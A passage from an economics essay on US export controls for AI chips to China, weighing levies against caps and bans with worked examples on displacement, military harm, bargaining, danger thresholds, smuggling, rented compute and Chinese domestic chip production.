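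The trade lawyer Thomas Howell disagrees, arguing in CSIS's *Export Controls* that the H200 doesn't compete with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, because the two use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory. But his comparison leaves out the B200, which uses the same memory as the H200. IFP also notes that TSMC's advanced processes share 85% to 90% of their tools, and that Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin in March 2026. If it did, the two production lines can't be fully separate. Howell's argument is stronger in the short run, because finished parts for one chip often can't be used in the other, and memory makers and TSMC plan their output well in advance.

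Displacement of American users is a reason to sell fewer chips, and it can also favour a cap over a levy. Suppose that in the base case sellers have 800,000 chips in stock, and each chip exported beyond those costs American users $6,000 in lost value that the sellers ignore. The cost of exporting another chip then jumps at a quantity that officials can find out, unlike the thresholds in a rival's capability, which are unknown. The best levy rises from $14,000 to $16,000 and the best cap stays at 800,000 chips. The levy had been better by $450 million, but now the cap is better by $300 million.

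American rules already try to prevent displacement by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers. Huang (2026) endorses the principle in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony of December 2026, saying that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. But an exporter can't know how TSMC or a memory maker would otherwise use its capacity, so IFP recommends that officials ask those suppliers directly.

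### Lost sales and research

Restricting sales might also weaken the industry whose lead the restrictions are meant to protect. In May 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. It pointed to the $5.5 billion that Nvidia expected to lose from restrictions on its H20 chip. That December, in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, ITIF welcomed H200 sales to China as a source of research money but opposed the 25% charge on them because it would take some of that money away.

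Nvidia, at least, is unlikely to run short of cash if its sales are limited. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research. It could have used that money to replace the $2.4 billion of Chinese sales without cutting any projects.

In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) make the stronger argument that controls act as a tax on research, because companies invest more in new products when they can sell them to more people. Even a company with plenty of cash has less reason to develop a chip if it can't sell it to a large country. Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

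Nvidia already can't make enough chips to meet demand. In August 2026 it forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 fiscal year, without counting any data-centre compute sales to China, and said that supply rather than demand was limiting its sales. Nvidia's Colette Kress expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that fiscal year. During the shortage, Chinese orders raise prices or displace other customers, but add little to output.

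Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run, but argue that companies plan research over longer periods, when the size of the future market still matters. This is reasonable, but Nvidia's recent behaviour suggests the effect is small for now. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), even though it was forecasting no data-centre compute sales to China. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in capital spending among the suppliers they studied, although capital spending isn't the same as research. The argument would matter more if the shortage ended, and it already applies more strongly to companies such as Qualcomm, which made almost half its 2025 sales to companies based in China.

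Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales, partly to give companies less reason to lobby for access to China. With less lobbying, the controls might last longer. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, and companies had little wish to anger their largest funder. By 2024 its share was 19%, and chipmakers had more to gain from lobbying.

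The cost of compensation depends on the instrument. In the example with one seller, a free cap of 400,000 chips leaves the company $2.45 billion worse off, and taxpayers would have to fund all of the compensation. A levy leaves it $8.05 billion worse off but raises $5.6 billion, which could cover most of the loss. A ban would cost the company the full $11.25 billion and raise no revenue.

Repaying a company's lost profits wouldn't restore its incentive to do research, since it would get the money whether or not it developed anything. The credit would have to depend on research spending. Even then, a company like Nvidia could claim it for work it would have done anyway. Bloomfield and Gordon acknowledge the objection that their plan hands public money to some of the world's richest companies, but reply that past research subsidies have been aimed narrowly enough to raise research rather than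 profits. A credit that covered only increases over a company's past spending would waste less, but even that could be expensive, since Nvidia's operating expenses rose 57% in a year.

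## How high a levy should be, and when a ban is better

The best levy equals the harm from the last chip worth selling, which is $14,000 in the base case of the running example. The levy depends on demand as well as harm. If the first chip does $1,000 more harm, the best levy rises by only $667, because the government allows fewer sales and so avoids the most harmful ones. If buyers value every chip at $1,000 more, the best levy rises by $333, because more sales are worthwhile and the last of them does more harm.

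A levy that is only roughly right still achieves most of the gain. Charging $7,000 instead of $14,000 loses $1.8 billion, while charging nothing loses $7.35 billion. Officials still need some estimate of the harm to start from.

### Pricing a military advantage

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, work out the best export tax on goods with both military and civilian uses. In their model, each country's households buy consumer goods, and its defence department spends tax money on military goods. National welfare is the households' gain plus a security term, which rises with the ratio of the country's forces to its rival's. Exporters ignore how their sales affect security, so the government taxes those sales.

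This example uses invented budgets to show how security is valued in the model. Suppose the United States spends $900 billion a year on defence and China spends $300 billion. If an American tax raises the price of everything the Chinese military buys by 1%, China's fixed budget buys about $3 billion less, and its forces shrink by about 1%. The United States would have to spend another $9 billion expanding its own forces to improve their ratio to China's by as much. Each dollar of extra cost to the Chinese military is therefore worth three dollars to the United States.

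In Alekseev and Lin's illustration, roughly 20 cents of each dollar of American chip exports to China ends up with the Chinese military, and roughly 10 cents returns to the United States inside imported electronics, so American buyers bear part of the tax through higher prices. With the invented budgets, the net benefit is 3 × 20 − 10 = 50 cents for each dollar the tax adds to the cost of these exports.

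The tax also drives away sales. If a 1% price increase reduces sales by σ%, the country loses the tax it would have collected on them. The best tax rate t balances the two effects:

t / (1 + t) = (budget ratio × military share − returning share) / σ

This leaves out the extra money a country can make by using a tax to raise its export prices. Nvidia, as a dominant seller, probably collects much of that already. The table applies the formula with σ at 1.3, roughly what Nvidia's profit margin implies, and at 4, for a buyer with closer substitutes.

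| Budget ratio | Share of sales reaching the military | Best tax if σ is 1.3 | Best tax if σ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 20% | 63% | 14% |
| 3 | 90% | No finite tax is high enough | 186% |

With σ at 1.3, the 25% charge that the US introduced in January 2026 would be right if the net benefit were 26 cents per dollar. Alekseev and Lin's own estimates are for other goods and assume equal budgets. Among the fifteen goods with the most military use, they range from 40% on aircraft engine parts to almost 200% on aluminium powder.

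The last row assumes that every chip staying in China helps its military. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* comes close to this view, arguing for a ban on all advanced AI chip sales to China because Beijing's policy of "Military-Civil Fusion" makes the distinction between civilian and military buyers effectively meaningless. If that is right and buyers have few substitutes, raising the tax always does more good than the lost sales do harm, so a ban is best. But a chip used to recommend videos isn't contributing to a weapon, even if the state could requisition it later. The right share to assume is probably between what the military uses now and what it could seize in a war.

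The running example takes the harm from each chip as given. In Alekseev and Lin's model, a sale is harmful because it saves the rival's military money, so substitution matters for a different reason. If the military could buy an equally good Chinese chip at the same price, the sale would save it nothing and the best tax would be close to zero.

Alekseev and Lin's model counts military purchases, but a rival might benefit most from using AI chips for research. They acknowledge that Nvidia's AI chips may be a chokepoint for innovation, even though ordinary semiconductors are easy to stockpile or replace with civilian versions. However, they leave the spread of knowledge to future work. Their calculation therefore leaves out automated AI research, the most plausible source of steeply rising harm.

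### What better odds are worth

For a fuller estimate, Alekseev and Lin model a conflict between the United States and China as a contest for a prize, in which each side's expected share depends on its forces. They infer the value of the prize from defence spending, assuming that the American government sets its budget so that the last dollar spent on defence is worth as much as a dollar left with households. Spending in 2018 then implies a prize worth 2.5 times annual American GDP.

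The estimated prize depends heavily on how many weapons the two sides already have. Counting only yearly budgets gives a prize of 36% of GDP. Adding each country's own stockpile raises it to about 180%, and adding allied forces brings it to about 250%. When stockpiles are large, another dollar of spending hardly changes the balance, so only a very large prize can explain why governments keep spending. Alekseev and Lin use the highest figure, partly because international security has worsened since 2018.

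Officials couldn't set a levy from the exact value of the prize alone, because they would also need to know how much the chips reduce America's chance of winning. At 2.5 times GDP, the prize is worth roughly $50 trillion, so 100,000 chips would do $6,000 of harm each if together they reduced that chance by about a thousandth of a percentage point. At the lowest value of the prize, the required reduction is still less than a hundredth of a point. No war game could detect a change that small. The method also assumes the defence budget is correct, so at best it gives the chip policy consistent with that budget.

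In their simulations, export taxes have only a modest effect on military strength. If the United States acts alone, its best set of taxes on all exports to China improves the military ratio by 1.7% in its favour. China's best taxes on exports to the United States improve the ratio by 2.1% in China's favour. If America's allies join in, the American effect becomes about three times China's, but reshipping goods through other countries cuts these effects by more than half. If Beijing can raise taxes to protect its military budget, the American gain drops to about 0.3%, and most of the cost falls on Chinese households. Subsidies that shift American production towards defence produce a gain of 11%.

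### If the only choices are no tax and a ban

Alekseev and Lin point out that a government may ban a good it would rather tax if it has no other way to restrict sales. This could happen in the United States, because the Constitution forbids export taxes, and the Tax Policy Center regards the 15% deal on the H20 as an export tax in effect. The government had the chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that it could collect the later 25% charge as an import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) describes that tariff as an export tax too.

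If the harm and benefit from each extra unit sold both follow straight lines, a ban is better than unlimited sales when the best quantity is less than half of what buyers would take without limits. As sales rise, the total net gain climbs from zero to a peak at the best quantity, then falls at the same rate and returns to zero at twice that quantity. Beyond that point, total harm exceeds total benefit.

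In the base case, the best quantity is 800,000 chips, just over half the 1.5 million that unrestricted buyers would take on average, so unlimited sales narrowly beat a ban. If the first chip did $7,800 of harm instead of $6,000, the best quantity would be 740,000 and the two policies would tie. The tie comes slightly below half because demand varies. Neither policy would then produce any net gain, while the best levy, $15,200 per chip, would produce $8.7 billion.

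A government that can't tax exports may still be able to cap them. A cap of 740,000 chips would gain $8.2 billion, nearly as much as the levy. The US Constitution forbids export taxes, but the United States already limits quantities through licences, so the constitutional rule is a better argument for a cap than for a complete ban on sales.

### Cheap chips in peace, none in a conflict

Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, starts from how governments bargain and reaches a different conclusion about the levy. Conflict does so much damage that rivals usually settle their disputes, and the side with less to lose from a conflict gets the better settlement. Kooi calls a country's ability to withstand conflict its resilience. Companies' investment and trade decisions affect resilience, but this effect is an externality for them.

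A government can improve its bargaining position by making conflict more damaging to its rival. Kooi finds that this is a reason to keep trade taxes low during peace and raise them sharply during conflict, because the rival then gains a great deal from trade and stands to lose it all if negotiations fail. Selling key components may also discourage the rival from building its own industry. Kooi gives the example of Russia selling gas cheaply to Germany so that German firms invest in factories that are worth little once the gas stops.

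The best levy on chips can be lower when a government can win concessions from the buyers' country. In the base case, with competing sellers, an American government that counts only its own country's gain would set a levy of $20,400 and sell 480,000 chips. If a conflict would destroy everything Chinese buyers gain from the chips, and the two governments have equal bargaining power, half of that gain comes back to the United States as concessions. The best levy then drops to $18,000 and the best quantity rises to 600,000 chips. If the United States could bargain for all of the buyers' gain, it would count that gain as fully as its own, and the levy would fall to $14,000.

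This strategy works less well with chips than with gas. A gas supply stops when the seller closes the pipeline, but chips already in a Chinese data centre keep working. A threat to stop sales would put only future chips at risk, perhaps a few years' worth of upgrades, while the chips already delivered could help China in the conflict.

Kooi also recognizes that the threat may not be believable, because once a conflict starts, the seller is tempted to return to the tax that earns it the most money. A government that expects to bargain again, or whose allies want it to keep its word, has more reason to carry out the threat.

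The rival can also refuse to become dependent, as Beijing seems to have done. According to CSIS, Chinese customs officials said in January 2026 that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, despite American export licences, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders. It later let a few companies import some of the chips while steering buyers towards Chinese ones. James reports that, even then, most of the chips America allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

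Kooi's own advice to a country in China's position would instead be to subsidise chip factories directly if it wants more of them, and to go on buying cheap foreign chips, because cheap imports aren't the problem. Kooi finds that the best trade tax is zero for a country too small to influence world prices. *An Essay on the Economics of National Security* (2025), a University of Chicago dissertation on the same theory, adds that industrial policy should target only a narrow set of industries. Like Alekseev and Lin, Kooi gives domestic investment a larger role in national security than a tax on a rival's purchases could play.

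The two theories differ most when tension is rising but trade continues. Alekseev and Lin would raise the tax as security becomes more important relative to consumption. Kooi would keep it low until bargaining failed, so that the rival still had something to lose. Alekseev and Lin's advice seems better for chips that give a rival lasting military capability. Kooi's fits a service that the seller can switch off and that mostly brings commercial gains.

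### A known danger line

Neither model includes a point at which harm suddenly jumps. It is uncertain whether compute has such a point, but suppose that in the base case the government knows there is one at one million chips. Harm rises as before up to that point, and any sales beyond it cause a large additional loss.

When demand is strong, a $14,000 levy lets through 1.1 million chips, so sales cross the line half the time. A $16,000 levy reduces sales to exactly one million when demand is strong and to 400,000 when it is weak. The higher levy is too strict when demand is weak, which raises the average loss from $150 million to $300 million. That extra $150 million is worth accepting if crossing the line would cost more than $300 million.

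The $16,000 levy still does better than the best cap, 800,000 chips, which loses $600 million on average. So a known threshold doesn't always favour a cap. The better choice depends on how close the threshold is to the sales the government would want anyway. If the threshold is above about 927,000 chips, a levy high enough to keep sales from exceeding it beats the cap. If it is lower, the levy needed cuts sales too much when demand is weak, and the cap is better.

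That result depends on demand never being more than $6,000 above average. Suppose there is also a small chance that θ rises to 60, so that the most eager buyer values a chip at $60,000 above cost. The table shows how many chips are sold under each rule and compares the average loss in ordinary years, excluding the cost of crossing the line.

| Rule | Weak demand | Strong demand | Rare surge | Average loss in ordinary years |
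|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy of $14,000 | 500,000 | 1,100,000 | 2,300,000 | $150m |
| Levy of $16,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,200,000 | $300m |
| Levy of $40,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | $10.2bn |
| Cap of 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | $600m |

Only the $40,000 levy would keep sales low enough in a surge, but nobody would pay it in an ordinary year. The government would in effect be banning sales almost all the time to protect itself against a rare event. A cap gives the same protection and costs far less.

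Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how likely the surge is and how much crossing the line would cost. If the surge has a 2% chance, the cap is better than the $16,000 levy once crossing the line costs more than about $27 billion. Below that, the government should accept the small risk, because the cap loses more than the levy in ordinary years and also blocks valuable sales during a surge. If crossing the line would cost $1 trillion, even a one-in-1,000 chance of a surge would justify the cap.

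A policy change in Beijing could also cause a surge like this, as could a technical discovery. Suppose American officials set a levy to suit the low sales under Beijing's import restrictions. If Beijing then lifted those restrictions, many of the earlier orders for more than two million H200s might return within weeks. Officials could raise the levy, but they would have to do so before the chips left the warehouse.

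### When the right number is zero

In theory, a very high levy is usually at least as good as a ban. Suppose the first chip does $32,000 of harm. When demand is average, the most eager buyer values a chip at only $30,000 above cost, so no sale is worthwhile. But when demand is strong, some buyers value a chip at up to $36,000 above cost. With a levy of about $33,300, they would buy 133,000 chips, producing an average gain of $133 million that a ban would give up. Selling no chips would be best at every level of demand only if the first chip did at least $36,000 of harm.

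The few buyers willing to pay such a high levy may be the most dangerous. A social media company might stop buying at that price, while a state-funded military laboratory might not. If each chip sold at $33,300 did $40,000 of harm, the levy would keep out the safer buyers and let in the ones the government most wanted to stop. Licences could in principle exclude the laboratory and admit the company. But if American Compass is right that officials can't tell civilian from military use, they can't rely on such screening. In that case, a ban is safer than a high levy.

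A ban can also be right when the gain from a few sales is too small to pay for supervising them. If the first chip does $24,000 of harm and demand is average, the best policy allows 200,000 sales, for a gain of $600 million. Inspectors, licensing staff and disputes over who may buy could use up much of that. In the base case, the gain from a levy is $10 billion, so supervision would have to cost more than that to justify a ban.

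If a rival could copy an important new design from a single chip, the first sale would also do most of the harm. In the base case, a ban would be best if that initial loss exceeded about $10 billion, the most that a levy can gain. A limit of a few thousand chips would then be the worst compromise, because it would cause almost all the harm and bring little of the gain. This argument applies only while the design is secret. Once the rival has a sample from any source, the initial loss has already happened and is no longer a reason to block further sales.

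### After the line is crossed

The same reasoning can support looser limits on a rival that has already passed a danger line. If the rival has obtained its millionth chip from other suppliers, the exporter can no longer prevent the jump in harm. The best levy then depends only on the harm from further chips. If each causes another $1,000 of harm, the best levy is $1,000 and the best quantity is 1.45 million chips, close to the 1.5 million that buyers would take without any limit.

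That is a reason to sell only if three things are true. First, further chips must do little harm, which would not hold if there were another, more dangerous line ahead. Second, the rival must be able to stay above the line without the exporter's help. Chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a rival with 1.2 million chips that retires a quarter of them each year would fall to 900,000 after a year without purchases. Third, the harm must not depend on running many chips at once, as a mass of simultaneous cyber attacks would, because limits on sales could then still end it.

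Finally, the exporter must have nothing to gain from delay. Suppose the rival needs imported chips to cross the line this year but will cross it next year with its own, at a one-off cost of $20 billion to the exporting country. At an interest rate of 5%, putting off that cost for a year is worth about $1 billion, which is more than the cap of 800,000 chips loses on average in the base case. The delay is worth more if defenders use the year to repair vulnerable software or build up their own forces. A cap can't delay the harm if it comes from a trained model the rival already has, because the model will keep working however few chips the exporter sells.

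## Smuggling, rented compute and home-made chips

A rival that can't buy enough chips can smuggle them, rent them abroad or make its own. All three are leakage, meaning compute that reaches the rival outside the rules, or from other suppliers because of the rules. The slope rule assumes there is no leakage.

### Whether a levy reduces smuggling

Smugglers profit from the gap between the price inside the restricted market and the price outside it. When demand is average, that gap depends only on how many chips people can buy legally. In the base case of the running example, a $14,000 levy and a cap of 800,000 chips both produce a $14,000 gap. Under a ban, the most eager buyer would pay $30,000 above cost, and a smuggler could collect all of it. The common argument that levies cause less smuggling than caps usually compares a moderate levy with a ban.

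Under the cap, the gap widens to $20,000 when demand is strong and narrows to $8,000 when it is weak. Under the levy, it is always $14,000, the cap's average. If smuggling pays only when the gap exceeds $16,000, the levy prevents it, but the cap doesn't when demand is strong. If smuggling pays whenever the gap exceeds $12,000, it always pays under the levy but pays under the cap only when demand is strong.

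The American levy of 25% is probably too small to be worth evading. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer who could get an H200 legally would usually pay the levy. But Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Washington doesn't allow China to buy these newer chips at any price, and the H200 is only a weaker substitute for them.

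A smuggled chip also has a different effect under a tax than under a cap. Suppose every $1,000 of price gap brings in 12,500 smuggled chips, identical to legal ones.

- Under the $14,000 levy, smugglers bring in 175,000 chips. The price in the rival's market is still cost plus $14,000, so buyers still want 800,000 chips in total. The smuggled chips replace taxed ones, and the treasury loses $2.45 billion.
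- Under a cap of 800,000, smuggled chips come on top of the legal ones. Smugglers bring in 140,000, and the rival gets 940,000.

Smuggling is higher under the levy than under the cap, yet the rival ends up with fewer chips. Officials could bring the total back to 800,000 chips by lowering the cap to 625,000, but they would need to know how much smuggling to expect.

### Why a leaky cap behaves partly like a levy

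In *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement* (2002), the economist Juan-Pablo Montero added cheating to Weitzman's comparison of taxes and quantity limits. He found that cheating makes no difference to the choice if the regulator knows the costs and benefits, but improves a quantity limit relative to a tax if the regulator is uncertain about them.

Montero (2004), in *Markets for environmental protection*, explains why. Inspections are expensive, so the regulator checks only some of the firms that report compliance. Any firm it catches pays a fine and must comply in the next period. When cutting pollution costs more than the regulator expected, more firms cheat and pollution rises. An ideal rule would also have allowed more pollution in that case, so the cheating moves a rigid limit in the right direction. In the notation used for chips, the levy's advantage becomes:

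Δ = γσ²(f − (2 − γ)b) / (2f²)

In Montero's model, γ is the share of would-be cheats who are complying at any given time. The formula is the same as Weitzman's when γ is 1. When γ is lower, the levy is better only if b is less than f / (2 − γ), which can fall as low as half the benefit slope, f. Montero had already pointed out in *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement* (1999) that any cheating makes the quantity limit better when the two slopes are equal.

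The same formula covers smuggled chips if smuggling grows in proportion to the price gap. Let L be the number of legal chips, Q the total that reaches the rival, and k the number of smuggled chips that each unit of price gap brings in. Then:

Q = L + k(θ − fQ), so Q = (L + kθ) / (1 + kf)

Withholding one legal chip widens the gap and draws in more smuggled chips, so the total falls by only 1 / (1 + kf) of a chip. This fraction replaces γ. The total also rises with demand, θ, even though L is fixed, which makes a leaky cap resemble a levy.

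In the next table, the levy and the cap are reset to their best values for each γ. Everyone's gains are included, and smugglers' spending is treated as waste. The second and third columns use a harm slope of 1.

| Share of each withheld chip that stays out of the rival's hands (γ) | Best levy | Average chips reaching the rival | Better instrument if b = 1 | Better instrument if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
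| 1 (no leakage) | $14,000 | 800,000 | Levy, by $450m | Levy, by $225m |
| 0.8 | $12,000 | 900,000 | Levy, by $288m | Levy, by $72m |
| 0.5 | $8,400 | 1,080,000 | Levy, by $113m | Cap, by $56m |

Leakage is also a reason to be less strict, because holding back one legal chip leaves the rival with only γ fewer chips. If γ is 0.5, officials must hold back two legal chips to keep one from the rival. The best levy therefore falls to γ times the harm from the last chip.

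For legal chips alone, leakage reduces the benefit slope to γf and the harm slope to γ²b. With γ at 0.8 and b at 1, these flatter slopes alone would leave the levy's lead almost unchanged at $432 million. But smuggling increases when demand is strong, so each legal chip then adds to a larger stock and does more harm. This positive covariance between harm and demand reduces the lead by $144 million.

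Montero's result assumes that a unit of pollution is equally harmful whether or not it is legal, which may not be true of chips. If smugglers mostly supply buyers who could never get a licence, such as military laboratories, the extra chips that arrive when demand is strong are the most dangerous ones, and smuggling no longer improves the cap. Governments may also enforce a tax more strictly than a cap, or the reverse. *Prices vs. Quantities with incomplete enforcement and different enforcement probabilities* examines the case in which the cap is enforced more strictly, and concludes that choosing between the two by the slopes alone can then be a mistake.

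### How many chips smugglers bring in

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. His statement is good evidence that smuggling happens, because his company sells the chips, but it doesn't show how much smuggling there is.

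The most widely cited estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS built a statistical model from cases in the press and extrapolated to unreported cases. The number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, or 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired that year. As a rough check, CNAS researchers found 132 online listings in China for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000, though they warn that sellers' figures are probably unreliable.

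Epoch AI made a larger estimate, covering a longer period, of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the compute of one H100, the H200's predecessor. The central figure would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, one using chips that allegedly went missing on the way to legitimate customers, and the other using the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells.

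The two methods gave similar estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true rate could be as low as 10% or as high as 80%, a range that would change the total eightfold. Two alleged cases also account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diversions. One involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese firms. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The rough agreement between Epoch AI and CNAS is weak evidence that either is right, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its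 dealer model from CNAS.

Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including its server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to a million chips. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the difference presumably passed through other countries.

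Much of that difference could be legal trade, since the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers are so expensive. They value this trade at at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that would be roughly 220,000 chips. Even if they are right about the prices, the public figures support only part of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on SemiAnalysis's private data.

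None of these estimates gives γ, which depends on how much smuggling changes when legal sales do. The closest thing to a test came in April 2025, when the US government blocked sales of the H20 to China. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that about 44,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled over the next three months. Before the ban, China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s in a little over a year, or roughly 50,000 a quarter. If the ban had caused all of the smuggling, it would have achieved almost nothing. But smuggling was already growing, and many buyers wanted Blackwells, which are far better than the H20, so much of it would probably have happened anyway.

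Better enforcement would raise γ, and it looks cheap. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double what the Bureau of Industry and Security spends on export enforcement in a year.

### Renting instead of buying

Most export rules apply when someone ships a chip or transfers it to a new owner. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia does neither, because the data centre buys the chips legally and keeps them. According to ABC News, Republican congressman Mike Lawler told the House that "physical export controls" therefore don't cover remote access. A levy or cap on chips shipped to China wouldn't cover compute rented abroad either.

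Rented compute was growing quickly. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their compute from data centres abroad and 22% from smuggled chips, according to the Korean news report *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). If earlier trends had continued, their total compute would have risen from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million. Renting would have supplied more than 40% of the growth.

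The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 depends on who uses a chip as well as where it is. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese, and data centres that operate as one network count as one. Those already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Some commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt.

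The rule is closer to a ban with a small allowance than to a cap. The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so the rule does not specify the total compute China can rent. Officials will set that total through the licences they grant. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

Early reports suggest that the rule is having an effect. 정 reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu is struggling to finish a model it had planned to release in November, and that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses its foreign compute. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays. These are the companies' own forecasts from the rule's first days, and they could overstate or understate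 its effect.

For Chinese companies, renting compute abroad is a close substitute for buying chips, so it flattens the benefit slope for chips sold to China and lowers γ. If blocking these rentals raised γ from 0.5 to 0.8 in the base case, the best levy would rise from $8,400 to $12,000, and the rival would get 180,000 fewer chips.

Taxing rented compute might work better than taxing chips, though American rules don't tax it. A provider can meter use by the hour and end the service, so this year's rentals don't add to next year's stock. In the earlier two-year example, the levy's lead was largest when none of a chip's compute carried over to the second year. Renting resembles that case, except that the customer keeps any model it has trained.

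### Stockpiles and subsidies

A rival can avoid a planned rise in a levy by buying early. Suppose demand is average and everyone knows that the levy will rise from $14,000 this year to $20,000 next year. If storage costs nothing, buyers will buy both years' chips now, 1.6 million in all. Without stockpiling, they would buy 800,000 this year and 500,000 next year. Caps set at those amounts would hold the total to 1.3 million.

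Stockpiling makes the benefit slope much flatter, because a small expected change in price shifts a whole year's purchases. It also flattens the harm slope for one year's sales, since stored chips do no harm until someone uses them. The first effect favours a cap and the second favours a levy, but the first is probably larger when a policy change is close. Stockpiling is less attractive over longer periods because chips age quickly.

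The rival's government could also pay the levy for its companies. Climate economists call a similar tactic "fiscal cushioning" (see *Prices vs. Quantities with Fiscal Cushioning*). In the base case with average demand, a subsidy of $14,000 per chip would cancel the levy and raise sales from 800,000 to 1.5 million chips. Under a cap, the same subsidy would raise the price but not sales, and the money would go to whoever collects the scarcity rent.

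Beijing could easily afford such a subsidy at the current American rate of 25%. The charge on a $27,000 chip is $6,750, so repaying it on all 787,500 H200s that the American cap was estimated to allow would cost about $5.3 billion. But the exporting country could respond by doubling the levy to $28,000. Sales would then return to 800,000 and its treasury would collect $22.4 billion, half of it from the rival's government. A subsidy therefore works only until the exporter notices it and raises the levy.

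A fixed subsidy raises demand, θ, without changing either slope. If the exporter can't predict the subsidy, it adds to the variance of θ. If the rival pays it mainly when preparing for a conflict, harm and demand rise together, which favours a cap. If a government were determined to get a certain number of chips at any price, the benefit slope would become very steep, so a levy would raise money without reducing sales and only a cap would limit the compute. So far Beijing has done the opposite and restricted H200 purchases.

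### Chips made in China

Chinese companies already make many AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026, up 86% from a year earlier, and all suppliers together shipped about two million there, according to IDC figures in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

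These chips provide much less compute than their number suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. If all the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of the year were that good, they would equal 286,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware rates one version of the Ascend 950 higher, between the H100 and the H200. These comparisons depend on the type of arithmetic, and some of Huawei's best figures use a number format that the older Nvidia chips don't support.

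Memory seems to limit Huawei more than processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend processors would take at most 20,000 of those wafers a month. But each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which no Chinese company yet makes in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year*). Huawei ships chips with own-brand high-bandwidth memory but hasn't said who makes it. Epoch AI expects the shortage to stop China from catching up with Nvidia before 2030, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least then.

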